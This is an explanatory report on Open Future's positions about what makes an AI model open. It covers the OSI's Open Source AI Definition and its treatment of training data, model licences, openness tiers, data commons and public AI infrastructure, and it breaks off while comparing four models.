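# Open Future on open AI models: definitions, degrees of openness and the case for open frontier AI

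## Open Future, the parts of an AI model and the Open Source AI Definition

An open AI model is one that its developer lets other people download, use and change. Developers differ widely in how much they share, and people disagree about how much they must share before a model counts as open. Software has an accepted definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that checks licences against it. In October 2024 the OSI published a counterpart for AI, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Open Future, a European think tank, took part in the discussions around that text. It has argued since 2022 about what a developer owes the public before calling a model open, and its main concern is training data.

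Open Future launched in March 2021 to bring the principles of the movement for open access to knowledge and culture into European Union digital policy (Open Future, 2021). It is a small Dutch foundation whose funders include the Open Society Foundations and the EU, according to its *Transparency* page. Alek Tarkowski, a sociologist who directs strategy, and Paul Keller, a political scientist who directs policy, run it and do much of its writing on AI, alongside the research director, Zuzanna Warso. Both men came from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free licences for photographs and texts. Tarkowski co-founded its Polish branch (PublicSpaces, *Alek Tarkowski*), and Keller sat on its board from 2013 to 2018 (Social Europe). They came to AI through a licensing problem. Researchers and companies had taken millions of photographs from Flickr, many of them under Creative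 Commons licences, to train facial recognition systems, and most of the photographers and the people pictured did not know. Open Future's *AI_Commons* (2021) project studied this as an example of the "Paradox of Open", the organisation's term for how openly shared resources can end up strengthening the most powerful companies.

### What a developer can share

To make a language model, a developer collects text, filters it and splits it into short units called tokens. Training software feeds the tokens through a large network of simple calculations, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. These numbers are called weights or parameters, and after enough rounds they hold what the model has learned. A separate and much smaller program then loads the weights and produces answers.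 The parts a developer releases determine what outsiders can do with the model.

| Part | What it is | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layout of the network: its layers and how they connect | Build the empty structure that the weights fill |
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run the model and fine-tune it, given the architecture and some code |
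| Inference code | Software that loads the weights and turns an input into an output | Run the model on their own machines |
| Training code | Software and settings for preparing the data and training the network | See how the developer made the model, and repeat or change the procedure |
| Training data | The texts, images or records the model learned from | Audit the data for private, biased or copyrighted material, and retrain |
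| Documentation | Descriptions of the data, the tests and the known limits | Check the developer's account and judge whether the model suits a purpose |

Weights are useless without the architecture and the inference code, so the OSAID defines a "model" as all three together. Someone who has all three can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples (legal questions with good answers, say) to adapt the weights to a new task. This costs far less than training from scratch. They can also test the model's behaviour for as long as they like. But they cannot look up whether a particular book or medical record was in the training data unless they have that data. To remove it and train again, they also need the training code, plus a great deal of computing power, which no release supplies.

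An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, training data and documentation, all under free licences. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper written in partnership with the OSI, classes Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as open-weight and names OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, among the models aiming at a stronger standard. It also notes that developers often call releases "open source" when "open weight" would be a better description.

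### Four freedoms and a missing source code

The OSI based its definition on four freedoms from the free software movement. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. These freedoms apply to AI with almost no change in wording, but it is harder to decide what people need access to in order to exercise them.

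Most users receive software as machine code, which anyone can run and copy but even experts struggle to change. The Open Source Definition therefore requires developers to provide the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. All Things Open points to the same test in the GNU General Public License, Richard Stallman's free software licence.

No part of a trained model fits this description exactly. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts models with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel line by line, and anyone can read those lines and reliably rebuild the working program from them. A language model's weights come from training rather than from a programmer. Its behaviour often emerges unpredictably, and even its creators have trouble repeating the training with the same result.

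The OSI rejects the comparison of weights to machine code and training data to source code, mainly because people usually modify a model by training the finished weights further, without using the original data. On this view, the weights are both the finished product and the raw material for the next version.

This argument works well for modifying a model but less well for studying one, and the OSI itself grants that training data matter for study. Much of the later dispute over data arose because the OSAID nonetheless makes access to the preferred form for *modification* a precondition of all four freedoms. The habits of people who modify models therefore also shape what people who want to study them will receive.

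Practice is also cited to argue that the OSAID is too strict. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open source offices, record the objection that developers have made thousands of Llama derivatives with new capabilities without Meta's training code or data-processing code. The OSI replies that the Open Source Definition never required developers to release their compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code, because compilers follow common standards. Training code is not standardised, so an outsider who lacks it is not in the same position as the original developer. The Llama derivatives show that fine-tuning works without that code, but not that an outsider could rebuild the model, for instance after dropping some of its data.

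### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative lists three elements in the preferred form for modifying a machine-learning system.

The developer must release the parameters under terms that the OSI approves. The definition mentions checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training) only as an example of what a release might include. The OSI wrote "terms" rather than "licences" because courts have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights.

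The code requirement is broader and covers the complete source code for training and running the system, including the software that processed and filtered the data. This code must carry an OSI-approved licence.

For data, the developer must instead publish "data information" detailed enough that a skilled person could build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes a complete description of all the training data, covering where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties provide, and say where to get them. Some of the listed data may cost money. The text gives no measure of substantial equivalence.

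These conditions apply whether a developer calls the release a system, a model or just weights. "Open source weights" in the OSI's sense must come with the data information and the code used to produce them, so an ordinary open-weight release does not qualify. The definition allows developers to require that modified versions carry the same terms as the original, as some free software licences do.

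The OSI's commentary goes further than its text. Its answers to common questions sort training data into four classes:

- open data, which anyone may copy and reshare, and which the developer "must" share;
- public data, which others can inspect for as long as they stay online;
- obtainable data, which others can get from a third party, perhaps for a fee;
- unshareable data, such as personal health records, which the developer must describe in detail.

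In an October 2025 talk, *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, the OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, summed up the requirement as the full dataset unless the law makes that impossible. Anyone applying the OSAID should instead go by its text, which requires information about the data, but not the data itself. A company that trained a model on an archive it owned outright could describe the archive thoroughly, publish none of it and still meet the wording of version 1.0, though it would fail Maffulli's version of the requirement.

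Version 1.0 is still the current one. The OSI had planned for a committee to suggest changes every quarter, but the menu on its *ATO 2026* (2026) page, posted on 1 December 2026, lists only OSAID 1.0. A revision may be some way off, since the OSI held the first of several meetings on the definition's future only in October 2026, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

### How the OSI drew the line at data

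The OSI began work in 2022 and at first planned to finish in 2025. Its partners thought that was too slow. They worried that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning, or that EU regulators would write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and required the definition to come with real examples of systems that met it.

In February 2024, four groups of volunteers each looked at one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV) and voted on which components an outsider needs to use, study, modify and share it. They worked from a list in the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project. According to the Open Source Initiative, a component with more than twice the average number of votes counted as "required", and one with between one and a half times and twice the average counted as "likely required". Training code, architecture and parameters were rated "required",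 while training datasets were rated "maybe required", one level below "likely required".

The Open Source Initiative acknowledges in its report to the board that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily, as a hypothesis. It wanted to test whether a definition that did not require the training dataset would admit Pythia, a research model whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, but exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences.

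The sorting came out as the OSI had hoped, which is some evidence that the line is workable but poor evidence that it is right, since the OSI already had a fair idea which systems belonged on which side. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find enough public documentation, and the OSI does not treat the results as certifications. Critics objected to the use of voting at all and to how the OSI chose its volunteers.

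The stronger defence of the data rule is the OSI's argument that requiring developers to publish all their training data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche of models that can be trained on open data alone. Developers often can't publish other data, because privacy law keeps medical records private, copyright law may permit training on a work while forbidding its redistribution, and communities protect much Indigenous knowledge under their own rules.

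### Open Future's part in the process

Tarkowski took part early, discussing the opacity of AI systems with Maffulli in an OSI podcast in August 2022 and joining a panel that October. Open Future was meanwhile finishing its facial recognition project. The final report, published in January 2023, recommended governing AI datasets as a commons.

He and Warso brought that idea to the OSI in a September 2023 webinar, *Commons-based data governance*. According to its abstract, open source frameworks had traditionally left data governance aside, and the session was meant to discuss, among other things, whether it was feasible to require that all training data be shared openly. So Open Future had raised the data question with the OSI several months before the volunteers voted on it.

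The OSI names Open Future among the employers of people who joined the drafting process in a personal capacity, but its staff do not appear in the published lists of the four voting groups or of the volunteers who reviewed systems. Their documented work came at the end of the process, after training data had become the most contentious part of the draft. In September 2024 Tarkowski wrote a first version of a white paper on data, and on 10 and 11 October he and Keller joined a workshop in Paris to develop it. The participants came from 15 countries and included people from Creative Commons, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Common Crawl. (The OSI's board report counts 18 participants, and the Open Source Initiative's *Open Data and Open Source AI* counts 20.) The participants proposed ways to design, license and regulate datasets for each of the OSI's four classes of data.

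By then the OSI had published a release candidate, a near-final draft, and version 1.0 followed on 28 October. The workshop took the definition's approach to data as its starting point, and the OSI described the white paper as a complement to the definition that did not depend on its release. Open Future therefore deserves neither credit nor blame for the data clause. It was not listed among the organisations that endorsed the definition at launch, but that alone doesn't mean it objected.

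The white paper appeared on 22 January 2025. Tarkowski wrote it, and 17 other people, including Keller and Maffulli, are credited as co-designers. The OSI is a partner and shares the copyright, and Maffulli signed the executive summary. The paper's central proposal, a move from open data to a wider data commons, is therefore a joint position of Open Future and the OSI.

The collaboration has continued since. The Open Source Initiative ran webinars on data governance from 1 to 3 October 2025, with Tarkowski on the programme committee. On the first day, in *A data pathway to building public AI*, Tarkowski discussed the European Commission's proposed Data Labs, which would pool data from many sources for AI developers. He argued that the labs should follow data commons principles so that the extra data serve the public interest.

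## What must be shared before a model counts as open source

Open Future's first answer concerned licences. In July 2022 BigScience, a network of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a language model covering 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Its Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lets people share the model freely but forbids certain uses. Tarkowski explained in *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL and openness of AI* (2022) that the licence's drafters started from Apache 2.0, a popular open source licence, and added thirteen restrictions. Some cover plain harms such as exploiting minors, but Tarkowski thought the ban on all medical advice was too broad because it also blocks ethical uses.

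Such a list breaks the OSI's rules for software licences, as RAIL's drafters acknowledged. Tarkowski cared more about whether those rules needed revising. In a guest post for the OSI, *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, he raised the possibility of accepting responsible licensing "as a flavor of open", but he had practical doubts. If every developer writes their own restrictions, the licences multiply and become hard to combine. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had already dropped two of BLOOM's restrictions by August. BigScience had not documented how it chose the restrictions. Anyone who wants to use a model for a forbidden purpose can turn to another model, so the restrictions prevent harm only if most developers adopt them. He left training data to Open Future's separate project on datasets.

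Llama 2 drew attention to the data a year later, when Meta released the model in July 2023 and called it open source. Tarkowski disagreed in Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023) because of two clauses in the licence. One excluded companies whose services had more than 700 million users at the time of release. The other prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which hampers the common research method of fine-tuning one model on text produced by a more capable one.

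He objected to some restrictions more than others. A cap on very large users could help a small organisation protect shared resources from the biggest companies, but Meta was using it to protect its own resources. The bans on harmful uses also broke the open source standard, but he thought a future standard might include them. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* likewise judged limits on behaviour separately from anti-competitive clauses.

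Meta had listed its data sources for the first Llama, but for Llama 2 it disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. Tarkowski took this as a sign that the company now saw its data as a liability. He wrote that a model could still be called "open source" if its data was kept secret, because open source practice had never covered data, but he wanted a new standard to require transparency. Mozilla had gone further and suggested that developers might have to release the data openly, which he thought "might be an overly strong standard".

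In 2024 Tarkowski endorsed Michael Weinberg's argument that licences are not proxies for openness in AI, and noted that the drafters of the EU AI Act had used them as one. By November, training data had become central to Open Future's case.

### The verdict of November 2024

Tarkowski and Keller published Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) four days after version 1.0 of the definition came out. They considered the OSI's decision not to require open data pragmatic, because open data are too scarce to train large models and developers say they can modify a model without its training data. But they thought the OSI had picked the wrong name. They conceded that training data do not match source code exactly, but argued that "source" can only apply to AI by analogy and that datasets fit the analogy best. They therefore thought "open source"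 should be kept for systems that include open data.

Open Future had asked nearly the same of developers since 2023. It wanted a full account of the data, and it welcomed publication of the data but did not require it. The label developers could claim for meeting these terms had changed.

### Is open data too scarce?

Tarkowski and Keller wrote that open resources were neither large nor diverse enough to train large models, so almost all open developers depended on text scraped from the web. Even critics of the OSAID accept much of this. Barker (2024), a developer who objected to leaving the data out, wrote that no combination of truly open datasets could supply even a fraction of the volume needed.

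The claim about volume is out of date. In February 2026 the developer Pleias released Common Corpus 2.5, with about 2.27 trillion tokens that it describes as public domain or permissively licensed, according to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion page for a European open source event. Meta trained Llama 2 on roughly two trillion tokens. Diversity is still a problem. Only 33 languages in the corpus have more than a billion tokens each, and participants in an EOLE workshop saw a gap in open data for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They also did not consider today's fully open models to be frontier models. Scarcity is no longer a convincing reason that developers who use only open data cannot train a large model, though it may still keep them from reaching the frontier.

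The premise also depends on what "open data" means, which Tarkowski and Keller left unsettled. EleutherAI trained Pythia on a published dataset, the Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo on another, Dolma. Both datasets contain web text whose authors never agreed to an open licence, and a licence on the collection cannot grant rights to the texts inside it. OLMo fails Open Future's test for "open source" if every text must carry an open licence, but it passes if publishing the dataset under an open licence is enough, and scarcity then matters much less.

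### Can people modify a model without its data?

This premise came from the OSI's volunteers, who had ranked training code above datasets. But developers are divided. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, endorsed the definition and said it supports the needs of independent researchers, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. Sam transcribed all 18 of the OSI's public meetings on the definition, then criticised the exclusion of training data in *The Missing Third Leg*.

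Work on OLMo gives the dissenters good evidence. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* describes researchers who used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. They needed the data itself rather than a description of it, because finding near-copies means searching the text. Ai2 made the model and has an interest in saying this, but the point is hard to dispute. Some kinds of study require the original data even though fine-tuning does not. That is a good reason for later work on the standard to look beyond the perspective of open source AI developers, as Tarkowski and Keller urged.

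### Was it pragmatic to leave the data out?

The legal case for the OSI's choice is strong. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who directs developer policy at GitHub, made it during the drafting. Reda explains in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* that the EU's exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works to train a model, but not put the copies online. If a website's owner has neither granted a licence nor opted out of mining, a developer may train on the text but may not republish it. A rule requiring republication would therefore bar open source developers from an exception that their proprietary competitors can use.

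Sharing public domain works is not always legally safe either, because what counts as public domain differs by country. The first version of Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the United States but still protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty between the two countries. Anyone who posts a dataset online has to consider the law in every country where people can access it.

The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds the example of the Pile, a dataset that went offline after an alleged copyright infringement. Sharing it appears to be legal in Japan, but its status in the EU is unclear. If open source required sharing the training data, Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, might qualify only in Japan, or lose its status when the dataset went offline. Some training methods never produce a dataset to release. In federated learning, for instance, a model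 learns from data that are held in many separate places and never pooled.

These objections are strong reasons not to require publication of the training data for every kind of openness, but weaker reasons not to reserve the name "open source" for models whose data is published. The developer in Reda's example could still train on the website, publish everything except the text, and call the result something else. Reda would reply that so restrictive a definition would have little practical significance. The problem of changing status does apply directly to Open Future's proposal, since a model could lose the name while its weights and licence stayed the same. Fixing the status on the day of release would avoid that, but later users could then no longer rely on the name to mean that they can get the data.

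Advocates of open data reject the compromise for the opposite reason, that it requires too little sharing. Open Future reported that many of them value open data as an end in itself, so they regard the OSAID as a form of open washing, which means calling something open when its terms or missing parts do not justify it. They also expected a data requirement to push more developers to share. Tarkowski and Keller answered that this would work only if there were an "openness gap", a large stock of data that people could share but don't. No definition will lead developers to release data where the law forbids it. But a company may have such a stock in its own archive, which the OSAID lets it keep closed.

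So far this leeway may matter little in practice. In 2025 a Brussels policy officer for the Open Source Initiative (OSI) claimed to know of no compliant system that withheld its dataset. In the discussion under the OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the officer argued that describing the data properly takes so much work that releasing them is almost always easier. A critic replied that the categories of private and purchasable data leave "a lot of wiggle room" for developers acting in bad faith.

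Judgements by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) give some support to that worry. While the definition was a draft, the OSI wrote that Falcon would fail even under a suitable licence, because its developers had not shared data information. In later answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI said that Falcon would probably pass if its legal terms changed. A closer review may explain the difference, but the "sufficiently detailed" standard is evidently not easy to apply.

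### Does the OSAID only ask for open weights?

Tarkowski and Keller wrote that the OSAID's level of openness corresponds to what many observers call open-weight models. This is the weakest part of their analysis, because the OSAID requires both training code and an account of the data. The usual description of open-weight models, as in an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), includes neither. The OSI argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that people who receive only weights inherit the original developer's decisions as defaults.

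Tarkowski and Keller's own article also counts against the comparison. They praise the OSAID for drawing a clear line on data transparency and cite Llama, whose weights are available but whose data are undisclosed, as a model on the wrong side of it. The comparison holds only in that someone who receives a compliant system may get no more of the data than someone who receives bare weights. That is a reason to find a third name for compliant systems, an option Tarkowski and Keller raise. Grouping these systems with open-weight releases would hide the extra work their developers have done.

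Their argument about the word "source" is better. The Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums* compares withheld data to the proprietary system libraries of macOS. The text editor Emacs is still open source when it runs on a Mac, although users cannot read those libraries. But the libraries only support Emacs from outside, and anyone can read and change Emacs's own code, whereas training data shape the model itself. If a model makes a strange mistake, a user without the data cannot look for the examples that led to it. The training code matters too, so if anything in AI should be called the source, it is probably the data and the code together.

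### Three hard cases

Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, which the OSI approves for software, but withheld the training data and code. A participant in the OSI forum's thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* called this open washing, arguing that the weights are the hardest part of a model to interpret. The OSAID excludes the model because it lacks data information, however permissive its licence. Open Future's preferred name for it would be an open-weight model. Under both approaches, open weights alone are not enough for a model to count as open source.

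A model trained on private medical records can meet the OSAID if its developer publishes the weights and all the code, and describes the records well enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Tarkowski and Keller would not call this model open source, because the records are closed. The OSI uses a similar example, a system that recognises bone cancer, and says a second hospital could retrain it on its own X-rays and get a slightly different system. In that example the OSI also asks for an anonymised sample of the data, which is not in the text of version 1.0.

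Neither the OSI nor Open Future wants the hospital to publish the records. The OSI's label credits the developer for sharing everything the law allows, which may benefit other hospitals a great deal. From Open Future's naming, those hospitals can tell that they cannot audit the original patients' data for bias. That warning is important for a medical system, though a label such as "open source, data closed" would work just as well.

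The third case is a well-documented model under a RAIL licence, such as BLOOM. It fails the OSAID because its terms forbid some uses, and it would still fail if all its data were published. Open Future would not call it open source either, at least under the existing definition, but Tarkowski and Keller criticised the OSI for ignoring how many developers use such licences, and held that a restricted licence can still be "a meaningful form of openness". The forum participant who criticised Mistral also wanted to count BLOOM as more open than Mistral's model, because outsiders with enough computing power could use BLOOM's code and documentation to train their own model. That seems right for anyone who wants to study how developers build models, but a company whose intended use is forbidden by BLOOM's licence will consider Mistral's model more open.

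### "Open model" and "open source model"

The preferred naming reappeared in May 2025 in *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, with support from Open Future. The other two authors came from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which decides what qualifies as a digital public good. Baker (2026) notes in *Europe and Open Source AI* that the Alliance requires all of an AI system's data to be made available.

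Open Future's glossary defines an "open model" as one whose architecture, weights and some documentation are available under open source licences. An "open source model" also includes the code and data used in its development, all under free and open source licences. Open Future acknowledges competing definitions and presents these as its own usage.

The glossary has only two categories, so it has no place for the OSAID's middle ground. The medical model would be an "open model", in the same class as a release with far less code and documentation. BLOOM would fit neither category because RAIL is not an open source licence, so on this point the glossary is stricter than Tarkowski was in 2022. Llama would fit neither as well, although people can download its weights. The paper also describes OLMo as "fully open source", which suggests that a published dataset can qualify even when some of its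 texts have an uncertain legal status.

By January 2026 the use of "open source" had loosened. In *European Public AI*, another policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) call on the EU to build a family of "permanently open-source" models that give users the four freedoms and open access to model code, architectures and parameters. They ask developers to use open datasets "wherever possible" and to document data sources and composition fully. A model trained partly on closed data could therefore satisfy the brief, though not the 2025 glossary.

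The authors do not present this as a change of position, and a short recommendation to policymakers is not a definition. But it fits their aims. They want models at or near the frontier, complain that European laboratories are short of training data, and ask the EU to confirm that its mining exceptions cover AI training on lawfully accessible material. As Reda pointed out, those exceptions do not let developers republish what they copy, so a strict requirement to share training data would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the programme.

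Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, expects the definition of open source AI to keep changing until people have more experience building such systems. Until then, she wants the EU to fund only projects that meet the OSAID, with more money for those that go further.

In May 2026 digital ministers from the G7, the group of large advanced economies, approved a shared vocabulary that they had developed with the OSI. They acknowledged in the text that the meaning of both "open-weight" and "open source" AI "remains contested". Their open source category allows a developer to withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible, according to EOLE, so the medical model could qualify but a company that chose to withhold its own archive could not. Systems whose developers publish everything, including the full training data, are called "Open Source AI with Open Data", according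 to the OSI's announcement, quoted in Chambers (2026), *Open Source when it comes to AI needs to meet something*.

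## Degrees of openness in models, data and public control

Much of the dispute over the OSAID was about where to draw a single line between open source AI and everything else. Open Future also works with scales that have several steps. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases by how many parts of a model the developer shares. Tarkowski's white paper with the OSI describes a range of ways to share data. The *Public AI* paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung ranks projects by how far they serve the public and are accountable to it. These scales have different authors, measure different things and do not form one official openness gradient.

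### Three classes of completeness

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness from openness, which the word "open" tends to blur. Completeness is how many parts of a model the developer releases, and openness is whether the licence on each part lets people use, change and share it freely. The paper cites a finding that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carried no licence, which leaves their openness unclear.

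They divide a release into 17 components and group these into three classes. Each class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must add | What may stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, test results, and short standard descriptions of the model and its data (a "model card" and a "data card") | Training code, inference code and training data |
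| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data | Training data and the code that prepared them |
| I, Open Science | Training data, data preparation code, checkpoints from during training, and a detailed research paper | Only optional extras |

A developer must release every part that a class requires to qualify for it, so an excellent paper cannot make up for missing code. White and colleagues prefer this rule to a calculated score because it shows developers what to release next.

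White and colleagues do not grade licences in this way. A release gets no class if any required part has a restrictive licence. They therefore count GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model under Apache 2.0, as open, but call BLOOM "source-available" because of its RAIL licence. They make an exception for the training data in Class I, which may have any licence or none. This suits datasets of web text such as OLMo's.

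None of the classes matches the OSAID. The OSI requires developers to release the code that prepared the data, but not the data itself, while the framework requires that code only in Class I. A medical model trained on private records could therefore meet the OSAID but reach no higher than Class II, and it would reach Class II only if its developer also published the evaluation materials. A hospital that wants to know what it can inspect would learn more from the label "Class II" than from knowing that the model meets the OSAID.

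### One threshold or several

Tarkowski and Keller thought in November 2024 that tiers would have eased the dispute over training data. People who insisted on open data could have had the top class, and developers who cannot publish their training data would have had a recognised place below it. The framework also avoids the most bitter part of the dispute because none of its classes has "open source" in its name.

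The OSI chose a single threshold, in keeping with its history. White and colleagues write that, by tradition, software is open source only if all of it carries an OSI-approved licence. The rule is useful because a programmer who sees "open source" knows what the licence permits without looking up a grade. Several grades of open source AI could have made the term less clear, especially if companies advertised it without the grade.

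Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who founded the European Open Source AI Index, think that no single definition of openness can work for AI. They compare openness to press freedom, which, unlike temperature, has to be judged on several measures at once. Their index records up to 15 features of each model, covering availability, documentation and access.

The two approaches are easier to combine than this suggests, because the framework already has a yes-or-no rule for licences and tiers for completeness. The choice of rule still greatly affects how some models are rated. BLOOM gets no class under the framework, but BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, came third in the European Open Source AI Index in August 2026. The index listed 123 model families, apparently from most to least open.

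Critics of tiers worry about open washing. In the white paper with the OSI, Tarkowski reports their objection that if open data is desirable but optional, models that people had criticised as wrongly labelled "open source" may fit the definition. The example given is Gemma, whose training data Google does not share.

Gemma was a poor example when the paper appeared in January 2025. Two months later, Google released Gemma 3 under its own restrictive terms, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Gemma* page, and those terms alone would have kept it out of every class. Google then switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, as Bastian (2026) reports in *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. The remaining requirement for Class III is documentation, and the framework demands little of it. A developer must publish a data card, but White and colleagues recommend most of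 its contents rather than requiring them. In *Gemma 4*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave Google's public summary of the training data a C. A company could enter the lowest class while telling outsiders little about its data, which makes the critics' objection stronger now than when they raised it. Stricter requirements for the data card would answer the objection while keeping the tiers.

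### From open data to data commons

The white paper sorts data into open, public, obtainable and unshareable, the same four types the OSI uses in its answers on the OSAID. The OSI uses them to set out a developer's obligations to the public, whereas Tarkowski argues that each type needs its own rules for sharing. His examples are OpenStreetMap (a free map of the world) for open data, Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages) for public data, and ImageNet (a collection of labelled photographs) for obtainable data. Unshareable data covers personal records and data protected by contracts or ownership rights.

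Advocates of open data traditionally asked whether a dataset could be opened. Tarkowski wants them to ask instead "how can as much data as possible be shared with necessary restrictions?" The white paper calls the resulting range of arrangements the data commons. Open data is at one end of the range and remains the best outcome. Arrangements further along give people more control over their data, for instance by limiting who may use it or specifying what users must give back.

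A restriction that looks like a loss of openness may persuade people to share data they would otherwise keep private. Suppose a community records speech in its own language to help people build AI tools. If it publishes the recordings without conditions, a large company can build a product from them and return nothing. But if it keeps them private, nobody can build an open model for the language, and the community loses too. One solution is a reciprocity rule, which requires anyone who improves the dataset to share the improved version.

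Some evidence suggests that people are becoming less willing to share. Tarkowski cites a Data Provenance Initiative study that found a sharp rise in websites using a robots.txt file to ask AI crawlers to stay away. He treats this as a sign of a broader change in attitudes, but the study covered only web content and doesn't show that website owners would share again if offered better conditions.

Tarkowski also wants more people involved in decisions about data. Developers tend to value a collection by the number of tokens they can extract from it, while archives, researchers and local communities may have other uses for it, or good reasons to refuse developers access. The white paper's proposals include better records of where data come from, institutions that look after data on behalf of others, ways for rights holders to opt out of AI training, and payment or other returns for contributors.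 It cites BigScience's work on BLOOM as a good example of careful data collection.

According to the paper, few of the proposed data trusts, data cooperatives and similar bodies have operated in practice, and fewer have grown. Working examples include the Development Data Partnership and the UN Biodiversity Lab. A small set of standard licences helped open source software spread, and Tarkowski thinks data commons need something equally simple. The Paris workshop behind the paper made little progress on this for obtainable and unshareable data, the harder cases where conditions on access matter most, because participants concentrated on open and public data.

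Tarkowski also considers sharing data only with approved users close to simply owning them, and he warns that a system of permissions could shrink the commons. Opt-outs may bias a dataset meant to represent a population if many people withdraw. The paper leaves open how much access can be restricted before sharing stops being meaningful. One reasonable test would be whether outsiders can get access on published terms that the holder applies to everyone, including competitors.

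A model trained on a data commons can also fall short of what Open Future thinks "open source" should mean. A group of hospitals might run a very good data commons by letting any qualified researcher study its records in a secure facility, but a model trained on those records would meet neither Class I nor Tarkowski and Keller's standard for "open source". The two positions are consistent, since a dataset can be well governed without being open. But the model's label would not show that its developer had followed the white paper's advice on sensitive data.

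### Six levels of publicness

A company can release a fully documented model and later abandon it, change the licence for the next version, or build only what is profitable. The *Public AI* paper's "gradient of publicness" is meant to account for these possibilities, which a list of released parts misses. Sieker and colleagues adapted its criteria from Jan Krewer and Zuzanna Warso's earlier work for Open Future on digital infrastructure, and took the idea of a gradient from Irene Solaiman's research on how AI models are released.

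Sieker and colleagues judge a project on three criteria. Public attributes are features such as open access and compatibility with other systems. Public functions are contributions to public goals, such as supporting research or filling a gap that companies have left. Public control means that the public oversees, funds or produces the infrastructure. They replaced the earlier report's term "ownership" with "control" to include arrangements other than state ownership.

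| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial components with public attributes | PyTorch, software for building models that Meta made open source | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Commercial infrastructure with public attributes and functions | Hugging Face | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
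| 4. Public provision of components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated speech | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Full set of public AI infrastructure on commercial computing | OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least for computing |
| 6. Full set of public AI infrastructure | Alia, a Spanish language model | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The separate ratings are more useful than the level numbers because a higher level does not always mean more public control. Control is high at level 4 but low at level 5. Sieker and colleagues rank OLMo above Common Voice because they value projects that bring data, models and computing together. But they also describe public control as the minimum condition for public infrastructure. By that standard, OLMo's position at level 5 is hard to defend, unless Ai2's non-profit status makes up for its dependence on Google,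 which supplied the computing power to train the model and hosts it on its cloud service.

Level 6 has a similar problem. Sieker and colleagues describe systems at this level as free from commercial dependencies, but elsewhere they list the near-monopoly on chip production as an obstacle to fully public AI. A public supercomputer makes a government less dependent on cloud companies, but it still has to buy the chips.

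The gradient is most helpful for explaining why open weights alone may do little for the public. A model can be free for anyone to download without any school or hospital using it. Sieker and colleagues say that Llama and the open-weight models from Mistral and DeepSeek serve public goals indirectly, because others build on them, but that secrecy about training data limits their publicness. A policymaker can use the three criteria to see what a project lacks. OLMo lacks public computing power, and many open-weight models lack transparency about data and a public use.

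### Four models compared

OLMo, Alia, Gemma and Kimi (a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) show how far the scales can diverge. Ai2 has released OLMo 3.1's weights, its training code, and the data for initial training and fine-tuning, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page.

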